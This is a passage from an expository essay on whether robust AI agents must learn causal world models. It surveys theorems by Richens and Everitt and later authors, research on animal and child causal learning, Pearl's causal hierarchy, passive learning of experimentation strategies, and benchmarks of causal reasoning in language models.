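| Power held on, lamp lit by hand | Power cut, lamp left alone | Lamp lit | q = 0.048 | P(lamp lit given do(power off)) = 0.05 |

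Setting the power changes how often the lamp lights, but setting the lamp does not change the power, so the graph's only arrow between them runs from power to lamp. In the second building, where the lamp is a master switch, a robot that always chose well with the lamp held lit would keep pressing until q reached 0.482, which corresponds to a probability of 0.97. We can therefore tell the two buildings apart from the choices of a sufficiently robust robot, though not from recorded episodes of lamp and power.

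The general proof works in the same way. The tester picks an intervention with unknown consequences and another that fixes every variable, so that the known payoff rule gives its consequences exactly. The two must favour different decisions. Let Δ be the difference in average payoff between those decisions after the first intervention, and Δ′ the difference after the second. If the second happens with probability q, the agent is indifferent when

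(1 − q)Δ + qΔ′ = 0, so Δ = −qΔ′ / (1 − q)

For the masked lamp, Δ′ is −1 and q is 1/6, so pressing is worth 0.2 more than not pressing when nobody interferes. This again gives P(on) = 0.6. To recover the whole graph, the tester holds all but one variable fixed and finds how that variable's probabilities depend on the others, starting with the direct causes of the payoff, then moving to their causes, and so on. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* explains informally that, to control the payoff despite disturbances, an agent must take account of how the payoff depends on its direct causes, and that the same reasoning applies to the causes of those causes.

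Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where the patients have already received some treatment. To make good decisions there without trial and error, the doctor needs to know how the treatment affects the diseases and how the diseases produce symptoms. A medical AI system that matched the doctor would need the same knowledge.

### What happens when the agent makes mistakes

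Real agents make mistakes, so the tester can locate the switching point only approximately. Suppose the robot's regret can be as high as 0.05 per episode. With the lamp masked, the wrong choice has a regret of |0.2 − 1.2q|, which is at most 0.05 when q is between 0.125 and 0.208. The robot may switch anywhere in that range, so the tester's estimate of P(on) may be anywhere from 0.57 to 0.63.

As the permitted regret grows, an agent's choices no longer let us recover weak causes, and then stronger ones. If rain lowers the probability that the power is on from 0.61 to 0.59, a robot that ignores the rain and always assumes 0.60 stays within its regret limit, so we can't use its choices to infer an arrow from rain to power. Richens and Everitt show that their method misses only causes whose effects are about as small as the regret, and that it never adds a false arrow.

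They tested the method on 1,000 randomly generated environments, each with a yes-or-no decision and two hidden yes-or-no variables, one of which caused the other. The permitted regret was a fraction of the difference in payoff between the two decisions before any intervention. Even when this fraction was 30%, the method found the right causal direction in about 90% of the environments, whereas guessing would be right half the time. The agents were programs rather than trained networks. They computed the better decision but chose at random between the two whenever the worse one was within the permitted regret. The results therefore show that the method tolerates mistakes by the agent, but they don't show that training produces agents robust enough for the method to work.

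### Agents that can pursue many goals

In a second theorem, the goal changes and the environment's rules stay fixed. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) considers an agent whose actions do change the state of its environment. The environment has a finite number of states, and the probabilities of moving between them don't change. The agent can see which state the environment is in and can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as fetching a tool and then repairing a machine, or a choice between several such sequences. The goal's depth, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. An agent with failure rate d reaches every goal up to depth n at least (1 − d) times as often as the best possible agent would.

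From such an agent's policy alone, a tester can estimate the probability P that a given action in one state leads to another given state. The error is at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − d)) )

If P is 0.5 and d is 0.1, the error limit is about 0.105 for goals of depth 51 and 0.053 for goals of depth 201. An agent that succeeds only a tenth as often as the best possible one (d = 0.9) has the same limit of 0.053 if it can manage goals of depth 1,801. The bound is weak for rare events. For a 1% chance that a button jams, an agent with d = 0.1 and n = 51 has an error limit of about 0.021, twice the probability, so it may not have learned that the button ever jams.

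The proof again relies on finding a switching point. Suppose that pressing a worn button starts a motor 70% of the time. A tester asks the robot to press it fifty times, and the robot's first action commits it to one of two sub-goals, either that the motor starts at most k times or that it starts more than k times. When k is small, the robot should bet on more than k starts. As the tester raises k, an ideal robot changes its bet at k = 35, the median number of starts, so the tester can estimate the probability as 35/50, or 0.7. More presses make the goal deeper and the estimate more precise.

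Richens and colleagues also tried a version of the method on agents they had trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. Yet the method recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, and this error shrank as the agents learned to reach deeper goals.

The result does not extend to agents that have only immediate goals, to be reached at the next step. Such an agent needs to know which action is most likely to succeed, but not how likely. If one button opens a door 90% of the time and another 20% of the time, a robot should press the first, and the same is true if the figures are 51% and 50%. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect policy for immediate goals does not usefully narrow down the transition probabilities. The single decision in the 2024 theorem reveals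 more because the tester can alter the odds by announcing different mixtures of interventions.

The model recovered in the 2025 theorem is called a world model, and it contains enough information to predict the results of actions but less than a full causal graph. Suppose each state of the environment consists of a lamp and a power supply, both of which the robot can see. A transition model gives the probability of each combination of lamp and power after each of the robot's actions. This model could be the same in the first building, where the power controls the lamp, and in the second, where the lamp controls the power. A robot could therefore plan for every goal equally well in both buildings without knowing which one controls the other. It would need to know this only if somebody else started setting the lamp. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments takes strictly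 more causal knowledge than pursuing new goals in the same one.

### Sequential decisions, hidden states and memory

Most robots, such as one moving parts around a factory, affect their surroundings before they collect a reward. The 2024 theorems exclude such agents, but Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025) prove in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* that these agents too must have learned the causal model if they can adapt to distribution shifts. They also provide an algorithm for extracting the model and demonstrate it with one agent and with several.

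The 2025 theorem assumes that the agent sees everything and never acts at random. Cifuentes (2026), in *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity*, removes both assumptions. For agents that may randomise, the proof requires a failure rate below one half, because an agent that tosses a coin between two sub-goals succeeds at least half as often as the best agent, yet its choices reveal nothing. The error bound is also looser. With P = 0.5, d = 0.1 and goals of depth 201, it is 0.079, compared with 0.053 for an agent that doesn't randomise. Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals, each a choice between two sequences, are enough to recover the model from an agent that doesn't randomise.

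His result for hidden states surprisingly covers even an agent that cannot distinguish any state from any other. This is possible because the goals refer to the true states. A blind agent can place an opening bet that contains all its knowledge, wander at random until the required number of trials has taken place, and succeed without ever finding out that it has. Cifuentes notes that if the goals referred to what the agent observes, a completely blind agent could be optimal while knowing nothing about the world. The result might also fail if agents had to reach their goals quickly.

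Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the limit on an agent's worst performance with a limit on its average regret over a specified set of tasks. This makes the condition far easier to check, because a tester can estimate an average from a sample. The conclusion becomes weaker in the same way: the recovered probabilities are accurate on average, and some may be badly wrong. Nayebi also shows that these choices can reveal what an action would do, but not in general what would have happened in the same episode had the agent acted differently. (Nayebi mentions further work by Harwood and colleagues from 2026 on recovering models in fully observed environments.)

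For partly hidden environments, Nayebi shows that simple bets on whether an event will happen reveal only whether its probability is above one half. To recover the probability itself, the tester has to let the agent choose between betting on the event and entering a lottery with known odds, and then vary those odds. Nayebi also shows that an agent with low average regret can't frequently confuse histories that end with the same observation but call for opposite bets, each with a clear advantage. If the agent's memory doesn't distinguish two such histories, it has to bet wrongly after at least one of them.

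In *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026) reach a similar conclusion about changes the agent isn't told about. Suppose a robot sees a lit lamp and has not been told whether it is in an ordinary building or one where the lamp works in reverse. It should press in the ordinary building but not in the other. If it does nearly as well as possible in both, its memory must contain information from earlier episodes that distinguishes them. However, that information could be just a label for each building, with nothing about how the building works. To prove that the effects of actions can be decoded from the memory, Yamin and colleagues must also assume that the memory is sufficient to predict the value of each action for a range of specially designed goals.

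### From a recoverable model to understanding

Richens and Everitt write that there is "no robust control without 'understanding'", by which they mean having learned a causal model of the system. They are partly concerned with human understanding. AlphaFold, for instance, predicts protein shapes accurately but has not improved scientists' grasp of how proteins fold. Richens and Everitt argue that if a system controls something robustly enough, people can always extract a causal model from the system and learn from that model.

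The theorems show that the policy and the causal model are informationally equivalent, meaning that someone who has either can calculate the other. They do not show that the agent ever performs this calculation, so the claim that the agent itself understands needs further support. Suppose a robot stores a table of announcements and correct responses, with the entry "stop pressing when the chance of a power cut exceeds 1/6". The figure of 0.6 is not in the table. The tester calculates it from the entry and the payoffs. Richens and colleagues accept that their own theorem has this limitation. It shows that the policy encodes a world model, but not that the agent plans with it, and it does not settle what the agent can properly be said to know. Freeborn's conditions also exclude from the agent's competence any information that only an outside tool extracts.

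The first of two good replies to this is that the recovered model is true of the environment. Older results, such as Leonard Savage's, show that an agent with sufficiently consistent preferences behaves as if it were maximising some payoff given some set of beliefs. Those beliefs may be false, and one can attribute such beliefs even to an agent that acts at random. The newer theorems recover the environment's actual probabilities to within a known error, so consistency alone cannot explain the agent's success.

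The other reply is that a table soon becomes impractical. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions: leaving it alone, reversing it, or fixing it at either value. Ten such variables allow 4¹⁰ combinations, or about a million, not counting mixtures of them. A trained network that handled them all would probably have to compute its responses from something more compact, and a causal model is an obvious candidate. But this argument only makes a causal model plausible, since the theorems don't rule out a compact method with no separate parts for the separate causes.

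Whether reliable performance under change is enough to show causal understanding depends on the account of understanding. On an ability-based account, an agent that copes with every relevant intervention already understands the causes, and the theorems only show how much information that ability requires. On a model-based account, the agent must also have and use an internal model, so evidence from inside the agent is also necessary.

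A bigger practical problem is that the theorems apply only to extremely robust agents. Nobody has shown that a trained agent copes with every mixture of interventions on every relevant variable in a realistic environment, and no finite set of trials could establish this directly. The CoinRun agent failed when the researchers moved a single coin. Richens and Everitt expect that agents robust to fewer changes will have some of the causal knowledge, and the door example supports this. If a robot copes only with power cuts while the lamp is hidden, we can infer from its choices how often the power is on, but nothing about the lamp. Nayebi remarks that no theorem can guarantee that an agent will make distinctions its goals never test.

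The theorems are easier to apply in reverse. If an agent's causal model is wrong in a way that affects the payoff, there must be an intervention after which it chooses badly, and a suspected error suggests which intervention to test. Suppose a robot in the first building wrongly believes that the lamp controls the power. With the lamp held lit and a 30% chance of a power cut, it will expect the power to be on 68% of the time, so it will press. The power is actually on 42% of the time, so pressing loses an average of 0.16 per episode.

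Failing to recover a model is weaker evidence than recovering one, because an agent may have an excellent model but plan badly with it, and its choices will then reveal less than it knows. The theorems also don't explain how an agent could acquire the model. If its training data are compatible with several causal graphs, no amount of training on them guarantees that it will learn the right one.

### Accurate prediction without a coherent model

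Some networks predict very well without having a coherent model of what they predict. In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) trained networks of the kind used in language models on turn-by-turn directions for taxi journeys in New York. The networks almost always proposed a legal next turn and could usually find a valid route between two points. By a standard assessment, they would appear to have learned the street map.

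The researchers then checked whether the networks treated routes consistently. Two routes that reach the same junction and have the same destination should allow the same continuations, while routes that reach different junctions should generally allow different ones. The networks often violated both requirements. The map that the researchers reconstructed to best fit a network's directions included nonexistent streets, some of which would have had to pass over others.

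They also forced detours by occasionally replacing the network's chosen turn with another legal one. Replacing just 1% of turns reduced the share of valid journeys from nearly all to about two-thirds for a network trained on efficient routes. A network trained on random journeys through the city did much better, probably because its training data included many inefficient turns.

These results are consistent with the theorems, which concern agents that perform well under a wide range of changes. The network trained on efficient routes scored very highly on ordinary journeys, but it no longer performed well when detours made its journeys unlike those in its training data. It therefore lacked the robustness from which a model could be inferred.

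Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) ask a similar question about physics in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* They trained a network on simulated orbits until it predicted the planets' positions very accurately, then trained it a little further to predict the forces on the planets. Its force predictions were poor, although a few examples should have been enough if it had learned Newtonian mechanics, since the same law of gravity determines both the motion and the force. The simple formulas the researchers fitted to these predictions were nothing like Newton's law, and they differed between samples of planetary systems.

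Saying that a network understands what keeps a planet in its orbit implies that it can answer what-if questions, such as how the orbit would change if the sun had twice the mass. Accurate predictions of ordinary orbits are not evidence of this ability. The network may predict positions without a concept of force, just as Kepler described the planets' orbits accurately decades before Newton explained them. The extra training might also have failed to bring out something the network had learned, but that possibility wouldn't justify saying that the network understands the orbit.

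## Can an agent learn causes by watching and reading, or must it act?

Language models learn mostly from text that people wrote for other purposes, and many robots learn from recordings of someone else doing the task. They cannot try anything out during this training, which may limit what they can learn about causes. Psychologists have studied a related question in animals and children, who learn partly by acting and partly by watching.

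### Animals and children

Woodward distinguishes three degrees of causal understanding. At the lowest, an animal understands that its own acts have certain effects, but not that the same acts by others would have them too. At the second, it understands that an act has the same effect whoever performs it. At the highest, it understands that the relation also holds when nobody acts, as when the wind shakes fruit from a branch. Woodward thinks human causal thinking is distinctive partly because people move easily between what they learn by intervening and what they learn by observing.

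*The development of human causal learning and reasoning* (Goddu and Gopnik, 2024) calls these three kinds first-personal, third-personal and impersonal. Its second dimension is how far the understanding extends beyond a particular context. An animal may know how to avoid one kind of predator but be unable to apply that knowledge to another, while a theory in physics covers a whole domain. The two dimensions can vary independently. Tracking a moving object by sight does not depend on the observer's own actions, but it applies only to a narrow range of events. Learning from reward can extend to many objects and situations, but it teaches an animal only about the effects of its own actions.

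On this account, a dog that expects its owner when it hears a key in the lock has learned only that one event predicts another. A dog that barks to be let out has some first-personal causal understanding, because it barks to change whether the door is open. Even chimpanzees and New Caledonian crows have difficulty learning causal relations from events other than their own actions. An ape that watches another crack a nut with a stone may then crack one too, but perhaps only because watching drew its attention to the stone and it learned the rest by trial and error.

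The trap tube is a well-known test of what tool-using animals understand. In 1994 Elisabetta Visalberghi and Luca Limongelli gave four capuchin monkeys a transparent horizontal tube with a small well in the middle of its floor. Food lay to one side of the well, and a monkey could push it out with a stick. Pushing from the end nearer the food dropped it into the well, so the monkey had to push from the farther end. One monkey learned to do this. The researchers then turned the tube over, which made the well harmless, but that monkey still pushed from the farther end. It seemed to have learned a rule about distance without understanding what the well did.

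The upside-down tube is a weak test, however, because pushing from either end now works, so the old habit does no harm. Francisco Silva and colleagues later found that human adults also keep avoiding the harmless well. A better test is to move the well towards one end, so that pushing from the end farther from the food sometimes sends the food into the well. Limongelli and colleagues did this with chimpanzees in 1995, and two of them succeeded.

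Gopnik and other psychologists tested children with a "blicket detector", a box that lights up and plays music when certain blocks, called blickets, are on it. In one version from 2001, block A set off the box by itself, block B did not, and then the two together set it off twice. In another version, the experimenter placed the blocks one at a time, and A set off the box three times out of three and B twice out of three. Each block was therefore on the box for the same number of successes and failures in both versions. Children of three and four usually called only A a blicket in the first version, but called both blocks blickets in the second. In a further experiment, children who had watched the box being set off could work out which block to remove to stop it, although nobody had shown them how.

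These children learned causes by watching an experimenter place blocks on a box. They saw the results of somebody else's interventions, which are more informative than correlations in a system that nobody disturbs.

### What observation leaves open

Suppose a robot watches three lamps through a window. Each is on half the time, and they seem to change at the same moment. There are two possible wirings:

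- Left → middle → right. The left lamp comes on at random, the middle lamp copies it with a 10% chance of error, and the right lamp copies the middle one with a 20% chance of error.
- Right → middle → left. The right lamp comes on at random, the middle lamp copies it with a 20% chance of error, and the left lamp copies the middle one with a 10% chance of error.

The table shows how often each pattern occurs.

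| Pattern | First wiring | Second wiring |
|---|---|---|
| All three alike | 72% | 72% |
| Only the right lamp differs | 18% | 18% |
| Only the left lamp differs | 8% | 8% |
| Only the middle lamp differs | 2% | 2% |

As with the lamp and the power in the two buildings, the robot could never learn which wiring is real by watching alone. Under both wirings, the right lamp is on in 74% of the cases in which the left lamp is on. If somebody switches the left lamp on by hand, the right lamp is on with probability 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74 under the first wiring, but 0.50 under the second, because there the left lamp affects nothing. A robot that could switch the left lamp itself would need about forty tries to tell the wirings apart with 95% reliability.

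This example follows one in *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa and colleagues, 2020), which also proves a general result about the three levels of question in Pearl's hierarchy. A level "collapses" into a lower one if every causal model that agrees with the true one on the lower level's questions also agrees with it on the higher level's. The paper's causal hierarchy theorem is that this almost never happens, in the sense that a causal model drawn at random from any smooth distribution has zero probability of having a collapse.

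When some variables in a causal model depend on each other, observations alone are never enough to determine the effects of all interventions. For any such model, Bareinboim and colleagues construct another model that produces the same observations, but in which one hidden variable drives all the observed variables and none of them affects any other.

They also show that experiments can leave questions about particular cases open. Suppose a trial finds that half the patients survive with a drug and half survive without it. The drug may do nothing, or half the patients may survive only with it and the other half only without it. No trial result would distinguish these possibilities. If a patient took the drug and died, that patient would have died anyway if the drug does nothing, but would have survived without it under the second possibility.

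The theorem doesn't rule out learning causes from observation plus assumptions. Even for the three lamps, observation rules out a wiring in which the outer lamps come on independently and both control the middle one, because the outer lamps are correlated. Bareinboim and colleagues stress that much of causal inference is finding out which assumptions are enough.

### Pearl's objection to deep learning

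Pearl (2018) lists seven tasks that he considers beyond the reach of systems that learn only associations. His argument applies to deep learning, whatever the network's design. He argues that a system that only optimises some property of the observed data stays on the lowest level of the hierarchy, whichever property it optimises. To move higher, it needs causal assumptions that did not come from the data.

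Tiehen (2026) takes this view as a premise in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, and illustrates it with church records from Murcia, Spain, between 1600 and 1836. The probability of rain on a given day was 71% higher if the church had prayed for rain in the previous month. The economists who studied the records think that droughts led people to pray and also tended to precede rain, so extra prayers would not have brought more rain. The correlation alone does not show whether prayer causes rain or drought accounts for both.

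Tiehen then argues that a theory of mind, the ability to explain behaviour by beliefs, desires and other mental states, is a causal theory, with claims such as "fear causes flight". An AI system could learn what "pain" means from a description of what causes pain and what pain causes, but only if it already understood causation. If language models cannot understand causation, they therefore have no theory of mind. They also cannot assert anything, if asserting something requires intending to cause a belief in somebody else. Tiehen argues that their fairly good scores on tests of theory of mind must come from some other mechanism.

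The later steps depend on disputed views about minds and speech, but the premise has a more basic problem. The causal hierarchy theorem applies to observations of a system that nobody disturbs, and text contains more than such observations. Butkus (2025) points out that data a learner receives passively need not be observational, because language describes interventions and causal inferences. Someone who reads a drug trial report learns what the drug does without giving it to anyone. If the priests of Murcia had tossed a coin each month to decide whether to pray, their diary would show a reader whether praying makes a difference.

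A collection of texts is still observational in one respect, since nobody intervened on its sentences to see which words would follow. A network trained on it learns which words go together. But correlations between words can carry information about interventions in the world, so a network at the lowest level for words can still rise above that level for droughts and rain. Pearl's objection holds for a network that sees only the three lamps. For a network trained on text, the question is whether it uses the causal information in the text.

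### Learning to experiment from other people's experiments

An agent might passively learn facts, such as which lamp controls which, or a strategy for finding out such facts. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023) argue in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models* that an agent can learn the strategy without acting in training, provided that it can act afterwards.

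In their formal argument, an agent learns from recordings of an expert who meets a series of systems with different causal graphs. On each system, the expert first intervenes on every variable in a fixed order, then uses the results to pursue a goal. The first phase is easy to imitate because it is always the same. Once the agent has carried it out on a new system, it has all the information the expert would have had. It can then in principle choose as well as the expert, though it must still learn how to use the results. This is consistent with the causal hierarchy theorem because the facts about the new system come from the agent's own interventions.

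To see whether agents would learn this in practice, Lampinen and colleagues trained a network to imitate an expert on randomly generated systems of five variables, A to E. In each episode, the expert intervened on every variable in turn, then was told to make one of them as large as possible. In training, D never influenced E, even indirectly. In the tests, the main influences on E ran through D, and the agent had to make E large. To do so, it had to rely on the results of its own experiments over a pattern that had held in every training episode.

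The agent earned close to the best possible reward. It might have done so with a cruder method, so the researchers compared its choices with four simple rules. One repeated the earlier action that had produced the highest target value. Another repeated the intervention that had changed the target most, reversing it if the target had fallen. The other two relied on correlations. The agent's choices matched the expert's strategy significantly better than they matched any of these rules. Further tests showed that the agent had to intervene on the new system because observing it was not enough.

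In a version with ten variables, a cue marked the five that mattered in each episode. The agent learned to experiment on just those five, even when the expert's demonstrations had not included that combination. This matters because an agent in a realistic setting can't try everything.

A harder set of tasks used images of objects that differed in colour, shape and texture. The agent earned a reward for picking up an object that was unique in one of these features, but it wasn't told which feature. It could first experiment, for instance by changing one object's shape and picking that object up to see whether a reward followed. It then had to choose among objects that were each unique in a different feature. Passive agents learned to do this and applied it to new combinations of features, but they learned more readily when training also required them to predict a verbal explanation of each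 result.

Explanations could even resolve an ambiguity that the recordings could not. In another experiment, the rewarded object was always unique in colour, shape and texture together, so agents could not tell from the rewards which feature mattered. Agents that had learned to predict explanations about shape later chose the object with the unique shape, and the same held for colour and texture. As Pearl requires, the causal assumption came from outside the observed rewards, but the agents still learned it from data.

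Lampinen and colleagues also tested Chinchilla, a 70-billion-parameter language model trained only to predict text, on a written version of the wand task. The instructions included four worked examples in which only two of the three features were ever relevant. Chinchilla could experiment and choose correctly when the third feature was relevant, but only if the examples included explanations or reasoning.

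These results refute the claim that passive learning can never produce a general strategy for finding causes, but they don't show how often it does. The graphs were small and had no feedback loops, the possible experiments were few, and every recording showed an expert experimenting well. The researchers expect more robust strategies from agents that also learn by acting.

### Causal parrots and an impossibility theorem

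Matej Zečević, Moritz Willig and colleagues defend a more sceptical view in *Causal Parrots* (2023). They accept that text contains causal facts, such as "altitude affects temperature", which a model can learn to produce because those words often occur together. They conjecture that when the training text contains such facts, language models answer causal questions correctly by reciting them, without inferring anything. In related work, Willig and colleagues concluded that we should not expect causal ability to generalise.

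The claim that a model is only reciting is hard to refute for facts that people have often written down, because a model that recites and a model that infers may give the same answer. Their answers should differ on a system that nobody has described. In the experiments with five variables, the link from D to E was absent from all the training data, so the agent could not have been reciting it. The evidence from Chinchilla is less decisive because it had been trained on a lot of text about colour, shape and texture, though not about which one was secretly relevant in a new episode.

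Roy and Parbhoo (2026), in *Why LLMs Fail at Causal Discovery and How Interventional Agents Escape*, try to prove that some failures are unavoidable. In the task they study, a model reads a list of which variables are correlated or independent and judges whether a causal claim must follow. They consider models whose score for an answer is a weighted sum of features. Suppose that a right and a wrong answer look nearly the same to the model, with a dissimilarity of at most δ. Then the difference between their scores is at most

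Bκ√(2δ)

where B limits the size of the weights and κ the size of the features. If B is 10 and κ is 1, the limit is 1.41 when δ is 0.01, but only 0.14 when δ is 0.0001. Roy and Parbhoo argue that δ shrinks as the number of variables grows, because the list of correlations becomes very long while the few words that decide the question stay few. The model would then need ever larger weights to tell the answers apart.

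The theorem covers fine-tuning, preference training and learning from examples in the prompt, but only in the lazy regime, where a network's internal features stay almost fixed and it learns only how to weight them. It shows that lazy training fails on such problems, but a network outside this regime can develop new features that make the two answers look different. How far the training of large models is lazy remains an empirical question. A model that works through the independencies one at a time may also avoid this failure, because its written reasoning about the two cases would soon diverge and δ would no longer be small.

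The paper's main example also confuses two kinds of failure. The paper claims that correlations contain the information needed to distinguish a chain, V₁ → V₂ → V₃, from a common cause, V₁ ← V₂ → V₃. But as Woodward pointed out, these two structures imply the same correlations and independencies. Even a perfect reasoner could not use correlations to tell them apart, so we can't learn anything from such an example about how language models learn.

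The experiments are hard to interpret for a similar reason. A fine-tuned network's accuracy fell to 35.1% on graphs with 21 to 24 variables. But the right answer to every question in this larger test was "no", so a program that always answered "no" would have scored 100%.

Roy and Parbhoo propose to avoid this problem by asking an unmodified language model many small questions, such as whether one variable would change if someone set another. A separate program uses the answers to update the probability of each candidate graph. This greatly improved the scores, but the method's guarantee can't hold in general. For eight candidate graphs and a 1% error rate, it implies at least a 92% chance of finding the right graph after a single yes-or-no answer, which can't single out one graph in eight. The "interventions" are also only questions to the model, so they can only reveal what it has learned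 or can infer. If the text is compatible with two wirings of the lamps, someone still has to flip a switch to find out which is correct.

### Words that make a difference

In *Words as Difference Makers*, Pietsch (2026) proposes how training on text could teach a network about causes. He thinks language models use a form of the method of difference, which John Stuart Mill made famous. For example, to find out which switch controls a ceiling light, one flips a single switch and leaves the others alone. If the light changes, the switch is relevant; otherwise it is irrelevant, at least with the other switches as they are.

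In Pietsch's account, the words so far are the circumstances and the next word is the effect. His example is the sentence "the English word 'dog' translates to the German 'Hund'". Both "dog" and "German" are relevant to "Hund", because changing either word would change the ending. Training adjusts the network's weights so that relevant words influence the prediction and irrelevant ones have little influence. This would explain why developers look for varied text and remove duplicates, since a repeated sentence gives no evidence of how the ending would change if one of the earlier words were different.

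Part of this has some experimental support. In *Models with a Cause*, Rushing and Gomez-Lavin (2026) trained networks of the kind used in language models on artificial sequences. The networks learned which items were independent of each other given other items, which is information that a method for discovering causes requires. They did so by learning which continuations were more probable than others, without closely matching the exact probabilities.

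The method of difference works only if the two cases agree in every other circumstance that might matter. An experimenter can ensure this by leaving the other switches alone, but a network can't control what its training text describes. Suppose it learns from church diaries in Murcia, in which entries that mention prayer often come before entries that mention rain. The word "prayer" then makes a difference to the network's prediction. If the diaries also mention droughts, the network can compare entries from equally dry months and learn that "prayer" makes no further difference. If they never mention droughts, reading more of them won't correct the mistake. Pietsch concedes that the structure in the text matches the world only if the training texts are suitable. His account shows how a network could use causal information in text, but the text must still contain that information.

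### Taking one's own actions as evidence

A network that has learned from other people's behaviour faces a further problem when it starts to act. *Shaking the foundations* (Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues, 2021) explains it with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. An expert knows which box contains the prize and always opens that one. A network trained on records of the expert's choices learns, correctly, that whichever box is opened contains the prize.

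Now the network has to choose without knowing where the prize is. It picks box 1 at random, in line with the expert's habits, and then predicts what is inside. If it treats the choice as one more event in the record, it computes

P(prize in box 1 | box 1 chosen) = 1

and is certain of winning, as it would have been had it picked box 2. The expert's choice was evidence because knowledge of the prize's location caused it. The network's own choice had no such cause. It has to treat the choice as an intervention, which removes the arrow from the prize's location to the choice:

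P(prize in box 1 | do(box 1 chosen)) = 1/2

Mistakes of this kind can persist even when the results contradict them. Ortega and colleagues describe a gambling machine with five levers. The best lever pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. An expert pulls the best lever 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. Suppose a network that imitates the expert pulls lever 3 first. The table, calculated from these figures, shows the probability the network should then assign to lever 3 being the best, starting from 20%.

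| How the network treats its own pull | Lever 3 pays out | Lever 3 pays nothing |
|---|---|---|
| As if the expert had chosen it | 82% | 33% |
| As an intervention | 43% | 8% |

A network that makes the mistake becomes more confident in lever 3 after losing, so it is more likely to pull it again, which makes it more confident still. In one of the researchers' runs, such a network pulled a bad lever 19 times out of 20. In all three runs where the program treated its pulls as interventions, it tried several levers and then settled mostly on the best one.

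A language model can make the same mistake in conversation. People who write that a restaurant serves cheeseburgers have usually seen the menu, so their sentence is good evidence of what is on it. If a model writes the same sentence as a guess, it may then treat its own words in the conversation as evidence about the menu. Ortega and colleagues imagine an ordering system that keeps returning to cheeseburgers however often the customer corrects it.

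Ortega and colleagues propose a remedy called counterfactual teaching, which trains the network while it acts, alongside an expert who has the hidden facts. The network predicts what the expert would do, samples its own action from that prediction and carries it out. The expert then reveals what they would have done, and training raises the probability the network gives that action. The network's own actions are now part of the history it learns from. Because it chose them without access to the hidden facts, it learns not to treat them as evidence about those facts. Ordinary training to predict what comes next is enough for observations.

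Recordings of the expert can't replace the expert here. If the network opens box 2 in an episode where the expert opened box 1, the recording doesn't show what would have followed. A recording in which the expert opened box 2 doesn't help, because the prize was in a different place. More recordings would have the same problem. Ortega and colleagues conclude that demonstrations are not enough in general, unless the learner also has hypotheses about what the expert knew.

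This is consistent with the success of Lampinen's passive agents, because the two experts differ. The expert with the boxes acts on information that the learner never sees. The expert with the five variables starts out ignorant and learns everything by experiment, in full view of the learner. An agent can safely imitate this second expert because the same experiments will give it the same information. When people record demonstrations for a robot, the demonstrator should therefore see only what the robot's sensors will detect, or do whatever is needed to find out the rest during the recording.

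## What do tests of language models show?

Text contains plenty of causal information, and researchers have devised many tests of what language models can do with it. The tests differ mainly in how much the model has to work out. Some only require the model to recall a causal fact that people have often written down. Others require it to calculate an answer from a causal model in the prompt, or to follow the consequences of a counterfactual premise. The most demanding tests require it to choose experiments to find out how an unfamiliar system works. The table shows what conclusion a good score on each kind of test would support.

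| What the model has to do | Interventions | Range | Level of description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall known causes | Changes that people have often described | Ordinary circumstances, rarely stated | Everyday words, such as "smoking" |
| Calculate from a supplied causal model | Setting any variable in the prompt | Causal models of the size and form tested | The tester's variables, often yes-or-no |
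| Carry through a counterfactual premise | The change that the premise describes | As far as the answer follows the consequences | Often mixed, from physics to politics |
| Choose experiments in an unknown system | Settings that the model could have tried | Systems built like those in the test | The controls and readings supplied |

### Recalling known causes

In 2023, Emre Kıcıman and colleagues found that OpenAI's GPT models answered counterfactual questions better than earlier methods did. Zhao, Yan and Hu (2026) report in *Contextual Causality with Large Language Models* that advanced models now do very well on such questions. The researchers do not take this as proof of robust counterfactual reasoning, because a typical question describes one event and asks what would have happened without it. If the event is as familiar as someone dropping a glass, a model can recall the answer.

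The survey also describes some common errors. Early GPT models often reported a causal relation where there was none, possibly because writers mark causes with words such as "therefore" but rarely mention that two events are unrelated. Qwen models, by contrast, tend to reply that a text gives too little information when it gives enough. Models from several families also do much worse at judging how strongly each of several causes contributed to an event in a long text.

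To find out whether a model merely matches familiar words, a tester can ask similar questions that have opposite answers. In *CausalFlip*, Wang, Zhu and Li (2026) ask whether higher umbrella sales cause traffic jams during the monsoon (no) and whether the monsoon causes both (yes). One question from each pair goes into the training data and the other into the test, so a model that gives similar questions the same answer will be wrong. A small model, Llama-3.2-3B, scored 52% on questions of this type after training on answers alone. Training on short written arguments as well raised its score to 89%, but this fell to 70% when the researchers put irrelevant sentences in front of the arguments. These results are weak evidence about larger models. The questions are also about familiar events, so a model still needs to know something about umbrellas and traffic to answer them.

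### Calculating from a supplied causal model

CLadder, which Zhijing Jin and colleagues released in 2023, is a widely used test of calculation. A program generates a small causal graph, some probabilities and a yes-or-no question from one of the three levels of Pearl's hierarchy, then puts them into words. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) calls the test closed because the prompt contains the graph and all the numbers, leaving the model nothing to discover. According to *Epistemic Regret Minimization* (2026), GPT-4 originally answered 62% of the questions correctly, where guessing would give about 50%.

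Current models do far better. Clarke, Karn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Causal Reasoning in LLMs*, generated 9,866 new questions with the same program. GPT-5.5 answered 94.7% correctly and GPT-5.6 Sol 93.5%, both in a reasoning mode that lets the model work through a problem before answering. GPT-5.5 did equally well on earlier CLadder questions that used nonsense words or contradicted common sense, so it was not relying on familiar facts.

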